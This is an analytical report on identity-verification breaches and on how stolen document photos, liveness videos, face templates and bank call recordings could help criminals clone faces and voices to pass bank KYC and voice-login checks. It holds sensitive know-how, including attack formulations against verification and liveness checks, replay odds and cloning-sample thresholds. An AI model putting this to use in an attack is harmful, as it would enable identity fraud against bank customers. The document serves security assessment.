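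Lapsus$ claimed to have much more, about four terabytes of data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. According to SecurityWeek, the gang put the material up for auction. It also published samples, including two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI system talking with contractors. If the videos are genuine, at least some interview video left the company, but they don't show how much.

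The gang's claim and the company's statement may both be true. Nolan equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold roughly 3,000 hours. If an interview lasts 20 minutes, that is about 9,000 interviews, or less than 0.2% of five million people. Stronger compression could fit several times as many, but even five times as many would be under 1%. Mercor could fairly describe that as a very limited subset, although it would include thousands of people, and the thieves would have each person's face, voice and passport.

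The lawsuits add less evidence than their number suggests. Contractors have filed at least seven class actions, according to a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. They allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, "facial biometric data" and screenshots of workers' computers. The phrase "facial biometric data" could mean photographs, templates or both. The law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes one complaint that gives sizes for the stolen data. The page attributes these sizes to public reporting, and they match the 211 gigabytes, three terabytes and 939 gigabytes that Lapsus$ announced. The complaint therefore appears to repeat the gang's claim rather than independently support it.

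Some plaintiffs also say that, before the breach, Mercor used recorded interviews to train AI systems without telling candidates clearly enough. Mercor calls the lawsuits' claims speculative and says it complies with the law. Meta, a Mercor customer, ended its work with the company after a security review.

### Four other cases

The remaining cases are less informative about faces and voices, but each involves a different weakness.

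AU10TIX checks identity documents for large online platforms. In 2024 it emerged that a set of its administrative credentials had been online for over a year, potentially giving strangers access to people's identity documents. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes age-verification laws, cited the case as proof that leaks of such data are only a matter of time. The case is weaker evidence than that, because working credentials show only that someone could have opened the records.

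In 2025 the chat platform Discord said that an intrusion involving a customer-support vendor may have exposed photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. Companies that handle such disputes sometimes ask users to hold the ID next to their face, so some of the photos may be selfies. The case also shows a gap in vendors' published retention schedules. A verification vendor may delete an image within minutes, while a second copy stays in a support ticket for as long as the support company keeps its tickets.

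The largest reported exposure involved IDMerit, a verification vendor, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. Researchers reported that about one billion records were exposed, which the company disputes. The reports concerned personal details such as names and dates of birth, so the records might not include any images of faces.

Sumsub sells document, face and liveness checks to cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial firms, so its archive is much closer to the one critics worry about than a license scanner's. The company disclosed a breach in February 2026 and said the intruder had not accessed biometrics or documents. If that is right, a vendor can be breached without losing its face recordings, perhaps because it stores them separately from the systems its staff use every day. Customers have no way to check Sumsub's statement, however.

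### Which kinds of data leak most often

In the table, "confirmed" means the affected company has acknowledged the exposure, and "seen" means a journalist examined the material. "Claimed" means the thieves say the exposure happened, and "alleged" means the allegation appears in a lawsuit. A dash means there is no public evidence either way.

| Case | Route of entry, and time undetected where reported | Details | Document image | Selfie | Video | Voice | Template |
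|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDScan.net, 2026 | Clients' cloud storage, possibly through APIs; five months (company) or over a year (seller) | Confirmed | Seen | – | – | – | – |
| Mercor, 2026 | Credentials stolen through LiteLLM; apparently days | Confirmed | Claimed | – | Claimed, with two samples | Claimed | Alleged |
| AU10TIX, 2024 | Credentials left online; over a year | Within reach | Within reach | – | – | – | – |
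| Discord, 2025 | Customer-support vendor | Confirmed | Confirmed | Possible | – | – | – |
| IDMerit | Exposed database, disputed by the company | Reported | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sumsub, disclosed 2026 | Intrusion into company systems | Possible | Company says no | Company says no | Company says no | Company says no | Company says no |

In these six cases, personal details leaked most often, followed by document images. Video and voice appear only in the Mercor case, where the evidence is a gang's claim and two samples. Templates leaked only if one allegation is read in a particular way. These well-publicized cases are not a representative sample, but the order is what one would expect from how companies collect and store the data.

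Many more companies hold personal details and documents than hold videos. A car rental desk or a dispensary serves customers in person and does not need a liveness check, so IDScan.net's clients had little reason to record videos. Personal details are also kept in many places outside the verification record, such as customer databases and support tickets.

File size probably also affects what a breach exposes. Suppose a person's details take up one kilobyte, a license image 300 kilobytes and a ten-second liveness video about three megabytes. For 153 million people, the details would fill about 0.15 terabytes, the images 46 and the videos roughly 460. Copying 460 terabytes out of a company would take a long time and be more likely to attract attention than copying the smaller files. Individual customers get less protection from this than the archive as a whole, since the videos of 1,000 wealthy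 customers would total only about three gigabytes.

No leak of liveness data has been confirmed, which is some evidence that such leaks are rare. Banks have used remote checks for years, and a thief with millions of face videos would have something valuable to advertise. But thieves who commit the fraud themselves have no reason to advertise, and a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. IDScan.net learned of its breach only after the seller had opened a public shop and used a security journalist's license as the free sample.

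## What a stolen face recording adds to a face clone

Criminals often need only one clear photograph to clone a face, so the lack of any confirmed leak of liveness videos offers limited reassurance. Extra angles and expressions improve the clone, but most of the measured improvement comes with the first four to eight pictures, and many people have already published that many. A stolen liveness video is probably most useful when an attacker can replay it unaltered.

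### How a photograph becomes a moving face

Cloning software combines one person's appearance with another person's movements. An encoder (a trained neural network) turns one or more pictures of the victim into numbers that describe her face, much as matching software computes a template. The impostor usually supplies the movements by sitting in front of his own camera. A generator then draws each frame, showing her face with his head position and expression. Because developers have trained the generator on thousands of other people, it can plausibly fill in what her picture doesn't show.

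There are two main versions of a face clone. A face swap starts from the impostor's video and replaces the face, leaving the impostor's hair, neck and background. Face reenactment starts from the victim's picture and makes it move, so the hair and head shape are the victim's. Amada and colleagues' detector for KYC checks is meant to catch both, and they assume an attacker can run either in real time.

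*MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-swap system for film work that keeps the inputs further apart. One part of the network reads only photos of the actor whose face should appear. Other parts read the expression, lighting and surrounding scene from the frame of the stunt double, and they tend to let some of the double's face through. The team measured this on computer-rendered characters, whose true face shape is known. On a scale from 0, where the result ignores the double's jawline, to 1, where it copies it, six of the eight earlier methods in the main comparison scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and the new system scored 0.34.

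A stolen recording can therefore improve only part of the result. More pictures of the victim help little if the software keeps copying the impostor's jaw. For the earlier model that did best on face matching, the jawline error was 0.115 with one picture of the target and 0.116 with 24.

### Why the document photo can be enough

Amada and colleagues set out the account-opening attack in a short notation. Call the victim *j* and the face image on her document *xʲ*. The bank's system runs two functions:

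- **FV**, face verification, takes two images and returns Verified or NotVerified.
- **LD**, liveness detection, takes a series of video frames and returns Detected if it finds a live person.

The system accepts the customer if it gets both Verified and Detected. The attacker has a generator *G*, which turns *xʲ* into a series of frames *G*(*xʲ*) that look like the victim and follow his own movements. If the generator works well enough, both tests go his way:

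- **FV**(*G*(*xʲ*), *xʲ*) = Verified, because the frames derive from the picture that the system compares them with.
- **LD**(*G*(*xʲ*)) = Detected, because the face can blink or turn whenever the app asks.

The only input that comes from the victim is a photograph, *xʲ*. The attacker doesn't need a selfie, video or template from her. The photograph can be ten years old, because a new bank has no later picture of her.

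In an account takeover, the bank may compare the attacker's video, *G*(*xʲ*), with a selfie from enrollment, *yʲ*. The test is then **FV**(*G*(*xʲ*), *yʲ*), and a match is less certain because the video was made from a different picture. If the attacker has stolen *yʲ*, he can use *G*(*yʲ*) instead, and the test becomes as easy to pass as it was for a new account.

A passport chip somewhat limits the first attack. Rantahalvari and colleagues explain that software can read the portrait from the chip and verify that the issuing country signed it. An attacker who holds the physical passport can still clone the genuine portrait, but one with only a leaked image of the passport has no chip to present and must find a service that accepts a photograph of the document.

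### Tests since 2022

In 2022, Li and colleagues animated single photographs and got them past representative commercial liveness systems. This is the best-known evidence that one photograph can be enough in practice. Rantahalvari and colleagues note that independent security testers later reported similar results against commercial KYC providers. Cloning software and liveness checks have both changed since, so the 2022 result is now better evidence that the attack is possible in principle than that it works against any product on sale.

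Later tests cover parts of the question:

- *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) reports that a face swap made from one photo of an author passed a test for blinking and eye movement. The team had written the test itself, and it was far simpler than a commercial product.
- *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks on adult websites, found that still images got past four of ten checks, 3D models past seven and ordinary camera filters past nine. An age check does not necessarily compare the face with a particular person's, so these results are about liveness more than impersonation.
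- Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 72 attack sessions with live face swaps against a system they had built. The app asked for between five and nine random actions, such as turning the head or covering the mouth.

In half of Firc and colleagues' attacks, the software used four photographs of the person it imitated, two from the front and two slightly from the side. In the other half, it used a model already trained on that person. The swaps completed the actions in all 72 sessions, but the team had discarded, without counting them, any sessions that timed out. The system's detector caught all but two of the swaps. So four photographs were enough to produce a face swap that could perform unpredictable actions on request, but usually not one that could get past a detector that checks for flaws.

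Nobody seems to have publicly repeated the 2022 test on current commercial identity checks and reported how often a single photograph succeeds.

### Four kinds of stolen material

| Material | Resolution | Angles | Expressions | Particular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document portrait | Small and printed, but often sufficient | One, from the front | Neutral | It is the picture a new bank will compare with |
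| Selfie | High | One, roughly from the front | Usually neutral | Recent, and may be the bank's own reference |
| Liveness video | Often lower per frame, with hundreds of frames | Several, if the check asked for head turns | Several, if the check asked for them | An attacker can replay it; may include speech for a voice clone |
| Template | No image | None | None | Useful only after software rebuilds a face from it |

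The portrait on a license is small, but it may still be large enough for making a face clone. Suppose a customer photographs her card so that it fills an image 2,000 pixels wide. The card is 86 millimeters wide and the portrait about 25, so the portrait is about 580 pixels across, and the face itself perhaps 390. Cheng and colleagues' system resizes every photo of the target to 448 by 448 pixels, and its main version draws faces at 256 by 256. A modern phone's selfie has far more pixels than such a system uses.

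Print quality and age are bigger problems for the attacker. A license portrait can have glare or a security pattern across it, and on some cards it is engraved in gray. When Cheng and colleagues gave their system a single black-and-white photo, it treated the lack of color as part of the person's identity. It did the same with glasses, a fringe, and long hair under a hat. Adding two more photos without the unwanted feature removed it in each case. A clone made from a gray portrait might match the card but look odd on live video.

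A selfie avoids most of these problems. It is recent and in color, and the customer took it following the vendor's instructions on lighting and position. But it shows her from one angle with one expression, so the generator has to estimate what her teeth and the sides of her face look like.

### What more angles and expressions add

A liveness video can fill in what the selfie leaves out. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much this is worth, although neither used liveness videos. Both measure likeness by the cosine similarity of two face templates, which is near 0 for strangers and 1 for identical templates. (For the invented four-number templates used earlier, the woman's selfie and license score almost 1, and her selfie and the stranger's photo score 0.09.)

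Cheng and colleagues compared each result with 24 other photos of the target. *FFAvatar* (Yao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) built animated 3D heads from frames of a person's video and compared them with other frames of the same video.

| Pictures of the target | Face swap, best-matching earlier model | Face swap, MYSTIQUE | Animated head, FFAvatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.467 | 0.817 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.852 |
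| 8 | – | – | 0.861 |
| 16 | – | – | 0.872 |
| 24 | 0.715 | 0.601 | – |
| 32 | – | – | 0.874 |

In the face-swap test, a real photo of the target scored 0.677 and a photo of somebody else scored 0.011. The earlier model reached 0.606 with one picture. A bank using this scale would have to set its threshold well below 0.677, or roughly half of its honest customers would fail. A score of 0.606 would therefore probably pass, and even 0.467 might. The scores in the last column are higher partly because frames from one video share lighting and hairstyle, so those scores are not comparable with the others.

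The animated heads are the nearest available substitute for a clone made from a liveness video, because their input frames come from one recording and show different expressions. Going from one frame to eight gave about three quarters of the improvement that 32 frames gave. It also reduced errors in expression and head position by about a quarter, and adding more frames hardly changed those errors.

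Other work suggests the same. *FastGHA* (2026) reports that animated heads built from two to six views differed only in fine detail. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), which covers generated portraits, not video, found that four reference images were usually enough.

If a liveness video works like these inputs, an attacker needs only a few well-chosen frames from it. A vendor that deletes the video but keeps half a dozen stills would therefore still hold most of what is useful for cloning the face. A public profile with half a dozen varied photographs might serve about as well as the video, so people who have published few photographs of themselves would lose more from a leak.

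Extra pictures add details that a frontal photo hides. Cheng and colleagues chose a first photo for their system that hid some feature of the face. A mole on the cheek and a gap between the front teeth appeared in the results once two more photos showed them, and dimples appeared with 24. A liveness video in which the customer smiles and turns her head would reveal such details.

These details probably matter more to people than to software. With five or more photos, the earlier model in the table outscored a real photo of the target, yet human raters preferred MYSTIQUE's likeness over that model's in 98% of comparisons. The earlier model may have scored high partly because its own encoder compares faces in almost the same way as the scoring software. A bank's matching software could overrate a clone for a similar reason. A parent on a video call knows about the gap in their child's teeth,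 so the extra pictures may help that kind of fraud more than the scores suggest.

No published study appears to isolate how much a liveness video improves a face clone. Such a study would have to clone the same volunteers twice, once from a selfie and once from the selfie plus the video, and try both clones against the same identity check. Yao and colleagues measured how good the heads looked but did not test them against an identity check. Cheng and colleagues used photos taken on different occasions, which carry more information than 24 frames recorded within ten seconds.

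### Rebuilding a face from a template

A thief who has stolen only templates must first turn them back into pictures, a process researchers call template inversion. The thief computes templates for a large collection of public face photographs, trains a network to reconstruct the photographs from those templates, and then gives the network the stolen templates.

The attacker needs more than the stolen file for this. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) assumes that he can also submit any picture to the matching model and get its template back, though he doesn't need to know how the model works. But a bank's app normally tells customers only whether they have passed, so an outsider would probably need a copy of the model or access to the vendor's systems.

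In laboratory tests with that access, faces rebuilt by inversion matched the original photograph 99.9% of the time and other photographs of the same person 95% of the time, at a threshold that lets through one stranger in 1,000. A second recognition model, which had played no part in training, matched the rebuilt faces to other photographs of the same person 94% of the time. On a harder collection, with large differences in age, pose and lighting, the 95% figure fell to 33%.

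Until recently, attacks failed if the attacker didn't know which model had produced the template. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained one system on templates from five kinds of model and tested it on templates from others. The table gives match rates at a looser threshold, where a random face would match about 1% of the time.

| Method | Matching model | Matches the original photo | Matches another photo of the same person |
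|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | Known | 99.9–100% | 88–99% |
| Four earlier methods | Unknown | About 1% | 0.1–9% |
| New method | One of the five it trained on | 92–99.8% | 61–76% |
| New method | Unknown (six models) | 35–47% | 19–21% |

The bottom row is the closest to a real theft from a vendor with a private model, although all the models in the test came from published research. An attacker trying to enter an account at another bank would be compared with a different photo of the victim, so the figure of about one in five applies. At the stricter threshold, which accepts one stranger in 1,000, it drops to between 15% and 17%. The success rate against unknown models has still risen from roughly chance to a level that a criminal with many templates could use, so a company can no longer assume that keeping its model secret makes stolen templates harmless. Protection schemes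 do not always prevent this. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes a successful inversion of templates protected by one such scheme.

Rebuilt faces are less likely to convince a person. According to *LBFTI*, earlier methods could produce faces that passed the software's check but had visibly wrong eyes or mouths. In a survey, 85% of participants judged the new method's pictures more similar to the original faces than those of its rivals. This is evidence of progress, but the most similar of four pictures may still not look like the same person. The attacker would also have to animate the rebuilt picture, which adds more errors. If the same theft gave him the selfie, he would have no reason to use the template.

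### Replaying the video unaltered

An attacker can also inject a stolen liveness video without any cloning. The face and its movements are real, so a detector that looks for the flaws of generated video won't find them. Injecting a stolen video also takes less sophisticated software than running a live clone. Three of the eight camera-replacement tools the World Economic Forum reviewed could play only media prepared in advance.

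Replay is most dangerous against passive checks, because the app gives no instructions that the recording might not match. A stolen selfie might be enough to pass one that accepts a single image.

A fixed recording is unlikely to match random prompts. Suppose an app chooses three different movements from a list of six and asks for them in random order. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so a recording of one sequence matches a new check about once in 120 attempts. The attacker's real odds are worse, because each movement also has to come at the right moment after its prompt.

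But an attacker who wants mule accounts may not care whose names they are in. If he tried each of 1,000 stolen videos once, he could expect about eight to fit the prompts, before allowing for timing. If the app asks for only one movement out of six, about 167 would fit. A large archive is therefore useful for replay even when any single video would almost certainly fail.

Some checks use a signal that requires no action from the customer. Two of the providers in *X-rated Compliance Theater* flashed a random sequence of colors during the check, which prevented the testers from reusing recorded video.

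Firc and colleagues point out that none of this stops an attacker who generates the response live, because a face swap copies whatever the impostor does when the prompt appears. Live swapping was still fairly uncommon in the World Economic Forum's sample of 17 face-swap tools, collected between July 2024 and April 2025. Five offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could send the result into a live check. Poor timing after a prompt was a common weakness. The review relied on the tools' own documentation. Its sample is now more than a year and a half old, so live swapping has probably become easier to get. For an attacker who still can't do it, the victim's video is more useful than her photograph.

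## What call recordings and voiceprints add to a voice clone

Cloning a voice takes as little material as cloning a face. A few seconds of speech are usually enough for a recognizable copy, and many people's voicemail greetings contain that much. Stolen recordings of bank calls could still help an attacker, because they contain the minutes of speech needed for a closer copy and show where the speaker has an account. They would be most useful for impersonating people who have never published a recording of themselves.

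### Where banks hold voices

Many selfie checks, including some of Entrust's, record no speech, so a bank's voice archive is often separate from its face archive. Other checks record the face and voice in one file. Chase, Monzo, NatWest and Starling use a selfie video to check both before certain account changes, according to Which?'s *The 5 biggest banking security threats and how to avoid them*. Video identification calls in India and Germany also capture both, as did Mercor's job interviews.

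Most of the speech a bank holds probably comes from its phone lines. Bank of Ireland was receiving more than 11,000 calls a day when it announced plans to identify callers by voice, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. A bank that recorded that many calls, averaging five minutes each, would collect about 900 hours of speech a day.

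A bank that identifies callers by voice also stores a voiceprint for each caller. When Barclays launched its service, it said it would enroll all telephone-banking customers automatically and ask on their next call whether they wanted to opt out (ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*). Some customers may therefore have a voiceprint on file that they didn't ask for.

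### How software copies a voice

Cloning software learns from thousands of hours of other people's speech how written words should sound. To imitate a particular person, it also needs a recording of her. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe a commercial Turkish system that makes two kinds of clone:

- For an instant clone, the software takes a short recording and the new text together and generates speech in that voice. The underlying model doesn't change.
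- For a fine-tuned clone, the company first trains a small add-on to the model, using one to five minutes of the person's speech. The training takes about two minutes.

Both kinds start from text. Voice conversion instead changes the impostor's own speech into the victim's voice, much as a face swap puts the victim's face on the impostor's movements. Delay is no longer much of an obstacle to using a clone on a live call, since the Turkish system starts speaking about a tenth of a second after receiving the text.

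The company makes every user declare that the speaker has consented. For a fine-tuned clone, the speaker must also read out a random sentence. A thief with a stolen recording could get an instant clone by lying about consent. To get a fine-tuned one, he would have to pass the live check or use cloning software without one.

### How much speech is enough

As in the face studies, researchers usually measure a clone's likeness by the cosine similarity between its voiceprint and one from a real recording. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.66 between two real recordings of the same person and 0.09 between real recordings of different people.

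Three papers from 2026 measured how the score changes with the length of the sample: *Alania-2*, *RSE-TTS* (2026), and Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*

| Speech from the target | *Alania-2*, 4 speakers | Turetzky and Adi, 3 systems | *RSE-TTS*, 30 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | – | 0.52–0.56 | 0.38 |
| 5–6 seconds | 0.56 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.45 |
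| 10–12 seconds | – | 0.62–0.66 | 0.52 |
| 20–30 seconds | 0.64–0.67 | – | 0.57 |

The papers used different recordings, so the trend within each column is more informative than the differences between columns. Each extra second of audio adds less than the one before. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 18 open-source systems. The gains flattened after roughly 8 to 12 seconds, although the stronger systems continued to improve.

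The scores for the shortest samples may be too high. Turetzky and Adi took each sample and its comparison speech from the same video, so both were probably recorded with the same microphone in the same room. *RSE-TTS* always gave its system one extra voice measurement from the full 24 seconds, even when the rest of the input came from three seconds.

Longer samples make less difference to listeners' ratings. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), the average rating for likeness rose only from 3.87 with two seconds of speech to 4.03 with eight, on what is normally a five-point scale. For a scam call to a relative, a few seconds may work nearly as well as a long recording.

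A longer recording lets the attacker choose the best part. Turetzky and Adi cut 30 seconds of speech into ten three-second samples and found that a well-chosen sample scored 0.08 to 0.10 higher than a random one. It was almost as good as a random ten-second sample.

Fine-tuning makes better use of several minutes of speech than instant cloning does. For four speakers, Saygili and colleagues' instant clones scored 0.65 on average and their fine-tuned clones scored 0.77. But one speaker's clone scored 0.68 after training on almost ten minutes of speech and 0.72 after only 78 seconds. Saygili and colleagues suggest that matching the recording session mattered more than the amount of audio. This is only one speaker, but if the result holds generally, a few minutes of a customer's calls to her bank could be more useful for deceiving that bank than an hour of her podcast.

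### Recordings made over the telephone

Many phone lines cut off the high frequencies of a voice and compress the rest, but clones made from such recordings lose little likeness to the speaker. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a paper on a speech system by its makers, compares several systems on real recordings that are mostly telephone-like and audibly distorted. Five of the systems were also tested on a standard English benchmark, and their likeness scores were only 0.03 to 0.07 lower on the poor recordings. The two tests used different speakers, so the comparison is rough.

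The score also compares each clone with the distorted recording, because no clean version exists. A system might therefore score well partly by copying the distortion. That would matter for an audiobook, but hardly to an attacker who plans to phone a bank, because the customer's real voice also sounds distorted over the phone.

Background noise is a bigger problem. When the noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, Saygili and colleagues' system skipped between 29% and 49% of the words. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026) found that cleaning the recording first made the clone sound better but less like the speaker.

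### How a bank compares a caller with a voiceprint

Speaker verification works much like face matching. The bank's software computes a voiceprint *e* when the customer enrolls and another, *c*, when somebody later calls in her name. It then calculates their cosine similarity:

*s* = (*e* · *c*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The bank accepts the caller if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Raising *t* keeps out more strangers but also turns away more genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line.

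Saygili and colleagues' live check works this way, with a threshold of 0.45. It protects people from having fine-tuned clones made without their consent. In a test with 13 people, it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of comparisons between different people (about 11 of 2,460).

Those impostors were speaking in their own voices. The company's instant clones, made from five seconds of speech, scored 0.56 on average. If the live check uses the same scoring software as the paper's other measurements, a typical five-second clone would pass it. The company blocks its service from synthesizing the sentence that the speaker must read, but someone could use another company's software instead.

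A similar voice can be enough to fool voice verification, even without AI. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*.

### Cloned speech against speaker verification

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. The researchers trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then tested the clones against a speaker verification model set to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors.

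The model accepted 82.7% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 43.1% from the third. The clones' average similarity scores were between 0.56 and 0.68, while genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, a threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would also reject many real customers.

The team tested the clones against a research model it had trained itself, although it wrote in the paper's abstract that they can bypass "commercial" systems. A bank's product may do better, particularly if it also checks for signs of synthetic speech. The test doesn't show how a clone made from ten seconds of speech would have performed, since every clone was trained on 20 minutes.

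Journalists have tried shorter samples on banks' phone lines. In 2023 Joseph Cox of Motherboard cloned his own voice from about five minutes of audio and, after several attempts, got past the voice check at Lloyds Bank. Apart from the clone, he needed only his date of birth (IT Brew, *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security*, 2023). In the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter played a clone saying "my voice is my password" and passed the checks at Santander and Halifax.

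These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but they give no success rate. The reporters were attacking their own accounts, so they had the right personal details. In the Santander test, the bank recognized the customer's registered phone number, which a stranger would have had to imitate or take over. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) says that cloned speech has also beaten working bank systems in independent security audits.

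### Can software or people hear the difference?

A bank can add a detector that looks for traces of synthesis. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Hong and colleagues' best detector had a rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems it had trained on. On 326 clips that included fakes from eight other systems, the rate rose to 24.84%.

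If a bank received 11,000 genuine calls and 10 cloned ones in a day, the detector at a 0.83% error rate would wrongly flag about 91 customers and probably catch all the clones. At 24.84%, it would wrongly flag about 2,700 customers and still miss two or three clones. The bank could adjust the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but would then miss more clones.

Phone compression can also make a detector less accurate. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, report that one simple detector's error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on compression it had not been trained on. They used recordings from 2019 and 2021, so the result is stronger evidence about compression than about current clones. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, a newer benchmark includes telephone versions of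 4,524 clips but has no published results for them yet.

Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Hong and colleagues added background noise to the test, their detector's error rate rose to 16.24%, but training with added noise reduced it to 2.55%. A bank could similarly train a detector on its own phone audio, though unfamiliar cloning systems would still be a problem.

On average, people are worse than software at telling fake speech from real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants correctly identified 71.2% of fakes, barely fewer than in a similar 2021 study, while a detector was right 94.5% of the time. The participants recognized only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7% in the 2021 study. People had apparently become more suspicious of all speech without getting better at detecting fakes. A call-center employee who reacted the same way would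 turn away honest customers more often.

### Which banks still use voice login

It is hard to find out how many banks still accept a voice as identification in late 2026, or whether any large bank has stopped because of cloning. Banks have little reason to announce such changes. HSBC and Schwab did not answer questions about the security of their Voice ID systems, according to NewsNation's *Bank warns of voice-based AI scams*.

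Amazon set May 20, 2026, as the end of support for its call-center voice identification. This is weak evidence that suppliers are retreating from voice biometrics, because Amazon recommended that its customers move to another voice biometrics company, and one consultant blamed Amazon's own handling of the product (Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*). Microsoft scheduled a similar feature for general release on September 15, 2026, and presented it as a way to reduce fraud (*Dynamics 365 Contact Center*, 2026).

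Some financial firms were still adopting voice identification. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that it would replace security questions and passwords on its phone line with voice identification from the beginning of 2026. Santander's system is more cautious. It combines a spoken phrase with the phone number the customer is calling from, so a voice clone alone should not be enough to pass the check (FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*).

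The US Senate's banking committee has cited the Lloyds test, according to NewsNation, but it is unclear whether any banking regulator has told banks to stop using voice login. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088* treated the design of Halifax's security, including voice recognition, as mainly a matter for the bank's commercial judgment. It also found it reasonable for Halifax not to discuss its security systems with customers. The ombudsman settles individual complaints and does not regulate banks, so the decision does not endorse the technology.

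### What hours of calls add

An attacker rarely needs a bank's archive to make an instant clone of a single victim's voice. If the victim has posted a video or appeared on a podcast, the attacker already has enough speech. Otherwise, a short phone call to the victim might provide ten seconds of it.

A fine-tuned clone is harder to make from short clips. Hong and colleagues say that an attacker needs 10 to 30 minutes of speech, which is readily available from social media, podcasts and public speeches. That is true of a chief executive, but a retired person who posts only photographs may have no public recordings of their voice. Recordings of four five-minute service calls would provide 20 minutes of speech, less the time when the employee was talking.

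The attacker may not need the better clone. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) used an older method to make clones from one sentence, from 16 sentences and from each speaker's full set of recordings. All of them scored above 0.70 on a speaker verification model. If a bank's system is that easy to fool, the attacker doesn't need most of the archive. A better clone would be more useful against a stricter system, but no published test seems to have compared short and long samples on a bank's own phone line.

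The customer information that comes with a call recording may be more useful to an attacker than the hours of audio. An attacker who clones a voice from a podcast still has to find out where the speaker banks. A call recording comes from a known bank and is usually filed under the customer's name or account number. It may also contain her date of birth, which was all that Cox needed besides his voice, and her answers to security questions. Those answers would be useful even if the clone failed, because banks often fall back on PINs, security questions or an employee when the voice check rejects a caller.

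An archive also makes it easier to attack many people. A criminal who had to find each victim's bank and record her voice might manage a few victims a day. With a labeled archive, he could start with a thousand customers and pick out those who had discussed large balances.

Old calls can also show how a customer greets people, hesitates or complains. No published study appears to have measured whether copying these habits makes a fraud more successful. They are unlikely to matter much to a bank employee who has never spoken to the customer. Her family would notice them, but she probably speaks differently to her family than to her bank.

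If a bank's customers log in with a fixed phrase, an attacker might get in without cloning the voice by playing a recording of the phrase, much like replaying a liveness video. The bank could reject exact copies of earlier recordings or ask for a different sentence each time, but neither precaution would stop a voice clone.

A stolen voiceprint is less useful than the call recordings, for much the same reasons that limit a face template. *RSE-TTS* shows that a small set of numbers can be enough to reproduce a voice, since its system reduces a recording to eight lists of numbers and one additional voice measurement. But its developers trained the generator to produce speech from those particular numbers, so a thief with a bank's voiceprints would need a generator that could use the bank's format.

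## Recorded attacks, and where the faces and voices came from

Criminals have used cloned faces to open bank accounts, take out loans, get into payment accounts and persuade an employee to send money. No such clone has been publicly traced to the archive of a bank or verification vendor. Where police or a court identified the source of the face, it was a lost or stolen identity card, a victim tricked into supplying the material, or YouTube. In several Chinese cases the criminals bought faces online, and nobody has said publicly where the sellers got them. The frauds that used bought faces are the most likely to have drawn on archives, if any did.

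### Victims who filmed themselves

*Gold Rush is back to APAC*, a 2024 announcement from the Singapore cybersecurity company Group-IB, describes GoldPickaxe, malware that posed as a Thai government app, such as one for receiving a pension. The app asked the victim to photograph her identity card and record a video of her face, and it intercepted her text messages. This gave the thieves what they needed to enter her bank account from their own phone rather than hers.

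The attackers behind GoldPickaxe probably wanted faces because Thai banks had started asking for them. According to Group-IB, the Bank of Thailand told banks in March 2023 to verify customers by face instead of by one-time code for transactions of 50,000 baht (about $1,430) or more. The rule took effect by July, and the earliest traces of GoldPickaxe date from October.

The resulting video resembles what a vendor stores after an active liveness check. According to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an alert from the Bangladeshi government's cyber response team, the malware has told victims to blink, smile, nod, turn their heads and open their mouths. The thieves therefore got archive-quality video without breaking into an archive, along with the victim's phone number and text messages, which an archive of face videos would not include.

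It is less certain that they used the videos. Group-IB states in its announcement that the group behind GoldPickaxe turns them into deepfakes with face-swapping services, but also that its researchers had not seen a documented case of criminals using the stolen data to enter a victim's account. The Thai police, however, said that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using the captured face scans to get past the checks.

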